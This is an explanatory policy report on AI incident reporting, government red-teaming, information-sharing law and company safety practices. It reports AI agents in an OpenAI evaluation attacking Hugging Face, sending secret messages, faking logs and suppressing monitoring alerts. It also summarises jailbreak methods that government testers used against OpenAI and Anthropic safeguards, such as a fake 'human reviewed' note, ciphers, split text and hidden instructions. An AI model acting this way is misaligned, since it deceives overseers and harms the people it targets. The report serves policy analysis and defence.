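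Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED likewise reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth category could have applied. It arguably did, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents' secret messages and faked logs were a different behaviour. But the state would also have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable officials could disagree about that.

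New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, but the amended act only takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

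| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing, certain near misses | Four business days | The exchange; affected organisations hear sooner | Proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | State emergency office | In force |
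| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm or disruption; for signatories, also serious cyber breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, so the European rules were more effective than California's at getting the incident reported to a government. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

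SAFE would cover much more than these laws do, but it couldn't require anyone to report. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Lawmakers would have to define a near miss carefully to avoid flooding regulators with minor cases, a risk the Frontier Model Forum has warned about. Some change looks likely, since Mission Local reports that OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53, and the governor's office says the law's design allows for updates.

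### A common format and public databases

A company with customers in California, New York and Europe could end up describing one incident on three government forms and a fourth for SAFE. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 that could reduce this work. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. The framework only provides a format for reports. It doesn't require anyone to report, and it neither sets a deadline nor protects people who report.

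The OECD also has a category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Most near misses would be hazards. If SAFE and the regulators used these categories, a researcher could combine their figures without working out what each meant by "incident".

Public databases already hold many cases. The OECD's monitor collects incidents and hazards from news stories, and volunteers and researchers add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from press reports. Both depend heavily on what becomes public. They could have included the attack on Hugging Face after 16 July, but not an escape that OpenAI had kept private.

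### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's much older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models it knew to be dangerous.

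According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and use the same definition, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents at most, though some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about and sent investigators mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

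OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count the number of customers misled, for example, and reach a far larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which would probably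 worry the company more.

The suit could make companies less candid. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's published account of agents that suppressed monitoring alerts and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise publishing less, or keeping near misses out of an exchange whose records a court could demand.

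On the other hand, the central accusation is that OpenAI's public assurances didn't match what it knew, and fuller disclosure would have weakened that accusation. OpenAI had also left most of the 80 incidents out of its public statements before California sued, so the suit can't explain the omission, although fear of lawsuits in general might. An investigation backed by subpoenas revealed the number of incidents after months of voluntary disclosures had not.

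## What role does government play, and what legal protection do companies have when they share?

California demanded OpenAI's records and learned from them how often the company had lost control of its agents. Governments also work with developers voluntarily, and can offer them resources that no company has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, secure computing environments and the ability to coordinate with other countries. Governments also already have contacts at the hospitals, utilities and banks that a serious attack would hit.

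The need for government help is clearest with nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge about building them is classified, so a developer's staff mostly can't tell which answers would help a bomb-maker. Anthropic therefore built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already uses the classifier on conversations with Claude, that early data looks good, and that the company will share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Other developers could then build similar classifiers with the NNSA without anyone publishing the classified information.

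### What government testers found

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had red-teamed their systems.

CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. The team first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and this combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

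CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A specialist in only software security or only language models might well have missed the attack, because neither half of it was enough alone. CAISI had seen the product before release but did this red teaming after release, when the public was already using it.

The British work took months. From May 2025, the UK institute tried to find universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards on biology, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers:

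- safeguard prototypes that it had not released
- versions of the models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- configurations with particular protections switched off

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. One group of flaws let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI doesn't give repair times for these reports.

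Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had disabled account bans for them, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. According to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

Both governments also tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters it uses to spot jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of finding:

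- A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation could get it past the classifier completely. Anthropic patched this.
- One universal jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests, which led to better detection.
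- Other universal jailbreaks split a harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic adjusted its filters.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by refining it repeatedly. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it wrote the account.

The testers could see the classifier's score for each attempt, whereas a criminal normally sees only a refusal. They therefore knew whether a change had brought them closer to success even when the attempt failed.

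These accounts are good evidence that outside testers with deep access find serious flaws that developers miss. They are weaker evidence of how safe the systems were after repair, because the companies wrote the accounts and chose the examples. Anthropic does not report the total number of flaws or how long repairs took.

### The agreements now in force

CAISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft, and xAI, bringing the total to five companies.

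NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer apparently doesn't have to fix what CAISI finds.

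CAISI's position has become less certain since then. The centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers can still learn from tests of their own models, but unpublished research doesn't help a bank or a developer without an agreement.

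### The US channels, in order

The US government has started or announced several other channels since the beginning of 2025. Most of them handle cyberattacks and software vulnerabilities, and it is often unclear whether they would accept a report of a jailbreak.

The earliest is a playbook from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which companies and governments plan for and respond to cyberattacks together. The JCDC held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through a fictional AI incident to find out how they would handle it. The second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

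CISA published the final version of its playbook in January 2025. It explains how partners can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, which protections apply, and what the agency does with a report. The playbook is still available, but CISA doesn't appear to have published figures on its use.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI threats. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen didn't want the centre to duplicate what companies already had. It doesn't appear to have opened since.

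### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains two measures relevant to information sharing.

The first is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury was to form it within 30 days with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them, and several companies may be scanning the same software. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the vulnerabilities are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

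The second is a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. The NSA's director uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. News reports often mistakenly describe this period as running until public release, which comes later.

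An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also rules out using this section to require a licence for new models.

Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and officials say they finished it on time. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have come out since.

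Some details have emerged from a White House meeting on 4 August with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the framework applies only to closed models, and officials would share its details only with companies at the meeting. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models are exempt. The framework therefore doesn't cover the models that developers can't repair after release.

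Commentators disagree about how voluntary the order is. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Latham & Watkins, call it "light-touch". *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as voluntary in form but emphasises the substantial system it creates for reviewing models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

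Events in June support Ji's view. The government imposed the Fable 5 export controls ten days after the order. 高 reports that later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. These events may well lead developers to volunteer for a 30-day review.

### The bodies that followed

In mid-July the White House announced a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the vulnerabilities that AI systems find. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the group as fulfilling the June order, so it appears to be the clearinghouse or the start of it. Developers of open models are included this time, although the White House didn't name any. The group doesn't seem to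 have published any results yet.

This could be the most useful new channel for the bank. If a model found a hole in payment software that many banks use, the group could get them a patch before criminals found the hole. The channel wouldn't obviously help with the fraud-awareness jailbreak, which no software patch would fix.

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

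The White House AI task force is supposed to put the accord into practice and may let companies set up a body to regulate themselves, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

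The task force will also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. CISA already partners with many of these organisations, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that the agency was involved in the project. A company could reasonably be unsure whom to call, since NIST named CAISI as industry's main contact in May, the June order made the NSA responsible for deciding which models to cover, and the task force took over coordination in October.

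| Channel | What companies can share | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models for testing, and details of their safeguards | In force with five developers |
| CISA's playbook | AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | Published; voluntary |
| AI-ISAC | AI-related threats, vulnerabilities and incidents | Planned; no sign of a launch |
| Voluntary framework under the June order | Closed models with strong hacking abilities | Officials say it is complete; unpublished |
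| Clearinghouse and coordination group | Software vulnerabilities | Announced in July; no published results |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | At work until February 2027 |

### The legal risks of sharing

Suppose the bank wants to warn five other banks about its jailbreak and send the transcripts to a government agency. Its lawyers would probably raise five concerns:

- Antitrust: competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Describing a jailbreak to a competitor is fairly safe, because it has little to do with prices or output. If the banks also agreed to stop buying from the developer until it fixed the model, they could be accused of a boycott.
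- Liability: a customer who later lost money to the trick could use the warning to prove that the bank knew about it. The developer might also sue if the warning was wrong and drove customers away.
- Public records: anyone can ask a federal agency for its documents under the Freedom of Information Act. There are exemptions for confidential business information, but the agency or a court decides whether they apply.
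- Trade secrets: the law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. Sending the filter's design to outsiders without a confidentiality agreement could end that protection.
- Privacy: real chat logs contain names, account numbers and whatever else customers typed.

The antitrust question is harder for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Telling a rival about a dangerous capability also reveals something about an unreleased product. If several developers agreed to delay their models until they had all fixed a flaw, the delay could improve safety and still look like an agreement to restrict supply. An industry body that set rules for its own members, as the October plan might allow, would raise similar questions. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems,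 but that statement is about cyber threats and predates these models.

The June order makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or a statute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists confidentiality, intellectual property and liability among the questions that agencies still have to settle.

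### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US statute on this subject is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its usual abbreviation, CISA 2015, is easily confused with the agency. It applies when a company shares a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for a cybersecurity purpose, and it deals with all five concerns to some extent:

- Companies can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, though the Act gives no cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.
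- Nobody can sue a company for sharing it in the way the Act prescribes. When the recipient is the federal government, the company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel.
- The information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws.
- Giving it to the federal government doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

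The Act also restricts regulators from using what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities.

Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends on the definitions. A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A security control, in turn, protects an information system and its data against unauthorised attempts to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Act also excludes actions that do no more than violate a consumer's terms of service, and many jailbreaks could fit that description. Courts don't appear to have ruled on how any of this applies to language models, but the most natural reading gives these results:

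| What a company shares | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that make the bank's invoice agent reveal customer records | Very probably | They defeat a control that protects data |
| A software vulnerability that an AI model found | Very probably | It doesn't matter who or what found it |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write malware | Unclear | The safeguard limits what the model writes, but the malware could attack someone's system |
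| The bank's fraud-awareness jailbreak | Probably not | It puts no system or stored data at risk |
| A test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon | Almost certainly not | The danger is to people, not to an information system |

A lawyer could argue that a model is an information system and its refusal training is a security control, so every jailbreak is a threat indicator. That argument might work for the malware case, but a model's knowledge of biology is much harder to fit into a law that Congress wrote about network attacks.

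The Act would protect most of what Frontier Model Forum members share about people trying to break into their models, some of what they share about jailbreaks, and almost nothing of what they share about capabilities. For the rest, they have to rely on their own contract, which can set the six members' obligations to one another but can't bind a regulator or a customer who sues.

### Whether the Act is in force

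In early December the Act was in force but due to expire within days. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Congress had extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill in September. On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would extend it to 19 March 2027. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) adds that the Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, although the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal.

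Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the responsible Senate committee, has been the main obstacle. He wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That obstacle may be removed next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee.

A lapse in the Act doesn't make sharing illegal, and what companies shared while it was in force stays protected. But a company's lawyers have to review each new exchange, and a warning about an attack in progress could be out of date by the time they approve it.

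### The complaint about ANCHOR-CI

The Act covers the information itself. Companies long relied on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for meetings in which government and industry discussed threats. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled CIPAC in 2025 and set up a successor in 2026 called ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure.

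The new council restores a formal place to talk but omits the liability protections that CIPAC gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the healthcare sector's information-sharing centre, says industry leaders relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. Without them, an executive who described an unreported incident to competitors and officials could worry about antitrust law and regulators.

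Weiss represents an organisation whose members would benefit from more protection, and there is no public count of what companies have withheld since CIPAC closed. The complaint still seems reasonable, because a bank could share a technical indicator under the 2015 Act, but a conversation about why its staff missed an attack for three weeks would often go beyond what the Act covers.

### How much protection should companies get?

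Industry argues that it needs more protection because everyone benefits from a warning, while only the company that gives it bears the legal risk. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the 2015 Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They argue that AI has made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Experts consulted by the GAO, Congress's audit office, also favour a long-term renewal, which gives the argument some support from outside the lobbying effort (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

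Renewal alone wouldn't close the gap for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, but Congress could add both to the definitions. It would be quicker for developers to describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object on antitrust grounds, as any company already can. The FTC's chairman also enforces antitrust law, so the October task force is well placed to explain what rival developers may tell one another.

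The argument against broader protection is that companies could use it to hide misconduct. California needed subpoenas to get OpenAI's records. If a company could protect such records from subpoena by first submitting them to a confidential exchange, the public might never learn of them. The 2015 Act doesn't go that far. It bars lawsuits over the sharing but still allows them over the poor security that led to the incident. A broader law could easily block both, especially if companies helped write it.

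Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument about the August framework, which big developers have read but most open-source developers haven't. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly argues that people shouldn't have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence.

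Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing information about AI than it was for network security. A typical threat indicator in 2015 was an internet address or a piece of malicious code. A jailbreak transcript from a real user may include details about that person's health, politics or finances, and removing the name doesn't always hide the person's identity.

The best compromise is probably to extend the 2015 Act's approach, including its limits, to serious AI flaws. Companies could then exchange jailbreaks and test results without fear of antitrust suits or records requests, but regulators and courts could still obtain the original logs from the company. The bank's lawyers could approve a warning to the other five banks the same afternoon. A customer who had already lost savings to the trick could still sue, and the bank would have to produce its records of when it first learned of it.

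## Which organisations have adopted these practices?

A company can claim to have adopted the NIST framework after doing very little, because the framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify the organisations that use it. Adoption can mean at least four things, which for the bank would look like this:

| Level of adoption | What the bank has done | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a framework | Mentioned the AI RMF on its website | The statement itself |
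| Writing a policy | Decided who tests the chatbot, when, and who may delay an update | A dated policy with named roles |
| Running red teams | Attacked the chatbot before the update | Reports that give the version, the attempts and the judge |
| Acting on results and sharing them | Tightened the filter, retested it, and warned the developer and other banks | A delayed or changed release, the retest, and the dated warning |

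Surveys mostly measure whether companies have published something about these practices, because websites are public while test reports and warnings to other banks are usually confidential.

### Ordinary companies

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk workers, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields in 2026. According to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey*, 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% had no active policy. The rest presumably had an informal or partial policy, or the respondent didn't know. Only 38% of respondents were confident that their board understood the risks of AI.

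The respondents chose to answer, so a rise of ten points could reflect a different mix of people in 2025. In a random sample, the 38% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a rise that large would be real. Organisations that employ risk specialists are also more likely to have a policy. ISACA has a reason to draw attention to gaps, since *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* ends by promoting ISACA's AI courses and three new credentials.

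Gallagher, an insurance broker, surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports that 43% had not implemented a formal AI risk-management framework, although 62% had trained employees to use AI and 55% had hired for AI roles. At most 57% therefore had a formal framework.

A framework normally includes a policy, so it would be odd if more companies had a framework than had a policy. However, the samples differ, and "formal framework" could mean NIST's, ISO's, or a short document that the company wrote itself. Gallagher also earns its revenue from companies concerned about risk, so its figure needs the same caution as ISACA's.

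An older academic baseline, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), covers 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions. It separates organisational measures, such as governance, from operational ones, which companies apply to particular systems. More surveys should do this, because a company can do well on organisational measures and badly on operational ones.

None of these figures measures how many companies use the NIST framework or how many red-team their own systems. There doesn't seem to be a good independent number for either. A fair guess is that between a third and a little over half of the companies in such surveys have a written policy or framework, and that fewer run red teams.

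### Frontier developers

The developers of the most capable models disclose more. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a frontier AI framework by December 2025.

The OECD also collects companies' own accounts of how they follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. It published the first 20 in April 2025, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several large Japanese technology companies and some very small organisations also took part. The OECD asks how each organisation tests a system, for example by red teaming, before moving it beyond development. Organisations answer in prose and the OECD doesn't audit the answers, so they are good evidence that an organisation has a policy but weak evidence of the quality of its tests.

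The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. According to the July 2025 edition, only three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber attacks.

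The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and a developer that tests well but publishes little can get a low grade. Both editions also predate the summer 2026 testing incidents, in which models from two of the three best-graded developers attacked real organisations.

There is less evidence that developers act on their tests. None of the six exercises in the study by Feffer and colleagues led a company to withhold a model. But on 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A halted release is more convincing evidence than a policy because it costs the company money and outsiders can see that it happened. They still can't see the test results behind it or how many other models were nearly halted.

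Adoption of the Frontier Model Forum's severity scale for jailbreaks is just beginning. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* confirms that version 1.0 has four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Version 1.0 therefore keeps a counterpart to each of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

The announcement includes praise from executives at five of the six member firms, all except Meta, but none of the five firms promises to grade its own jailbreaks with the scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, a test that Anthropic's draft lacked.

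### Microsoft and the NIST framework

Microsoft is one of the easier companies in which to trace how the NIST framework is applied in actual tests. It organised its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, in 2024, around the framework's four functions. Its Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide policy, and a central red team, formed in 2018, attacks products that other teams build.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) reports that the red team had carried out more than 80 exercises on more than 100 products by October 2024. In one, the testers jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to see whether it could run a scam by itself. The resulting system could talk a victim through the scam. The bank's red teamer stopped at a text message, so a spoken scam would be a natural next test for her.

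In another exercise, the testers found an outdated component in a video-processing application and could use it to access restricted parts of the system. They would have missed this if they had tested only the model.

Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how often its red team's findings have delayed or stopped a product, so outsiders can't tell how much power the team has over releases. The company does share its methods, giving away its PyRIT toolkit and working with CAISI on common tests. However, its public record is mostly of sharing tools, which is much less awkward than sharing unrepaired flaws.

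### The financial sector's version

Banks have their own adaptation of the NIST framework. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry nonprofit, had developed with more than 100 financial institutions. It turns NIST's broad outcomes into 230 control objectives, which are easier to audit.

A firm starts with a questionnaire about how it uses AI. Its answers place it in one of four stages of adoption, with more controls to put in place at later stages. A credit union with one simple chatbot can therefore work through a much shorter list than a global bank that uses AI in its lending decisions.

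Suppose the example bank adopts this version:

1. It names a senior manager as the owner of the chatbot and records which controls apply.
2. It assigns the red teaming to staff who didn't build the system. Banks are used to this, because US regulators told them in 2011 to have independent people validate their models.
3. A release committee sees the 35% success rate and holds the update until the filter has passed a retest.
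4. The bank sends a warning through FS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for the financial sector.

Finance is a promising early adopter because most of the necessary staff and channels existed before generative AI. Bank examiners can also ask to see the records, so a bank that cites the framework without following it runs a risk that a software company doesn't. But this only describes how adoption could work. Neither the Treasury nor the institute appears to have published how many firms use the framework, how many of them run red teams, or what those teams have found. Other sectors are further behind. NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure was still only a concept note in April.

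### Small firms that buy their models

A mortgage broker with twelve employees has no red team and can't retrain the model behind its chatbot. It has to rely largely on what the seller tells it. It can still do a few useful things cheaply:

- read the developer's published test results and check that they cover the version on sale
- turn on the filters that the hosting company offers
- run a few dozen attacks with a free tool, using its own instructions and sample documents
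- require the seller, in the contract, to report flaws and changes of model

Certificates can save the broker some of this work. Many software companies already give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines their security controls. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer to combine it with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents based on technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers this promising but warns that the market will have gaps if smaller firms can't afford assurance. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in praising certificates. The warning about cost is more persuasive because it goes against the firm's interest in high fees.

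A certificate would cover the seller's product as the assessors tested it. If the broker then connected the agent to a folder of customers' payslips, that would create a risk the assessors had not examined.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Frontier developers are now supposed to get outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord, officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

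The accord has four layers, as Mascellino describes:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risk that they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

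If companies followed it properly, directors as well as engineers would be responsible for making sure that a red team's findings led to fixes. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of these measures.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the White House task force on AI and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

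| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. The companies firmly committed to the internal team and the auditor, whose job is to "monitor model safety", but each said only that it "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

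The order of the dates is a problem because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The directors are due to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when the auditor will probably have little to tell them. Nothing specifies when an audit must finish or whether the public will see it. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, which would be evidence that it has a policy but wouldn't show that any testing had taken place.

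Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face accepted a similar limit on scope, agreeing not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

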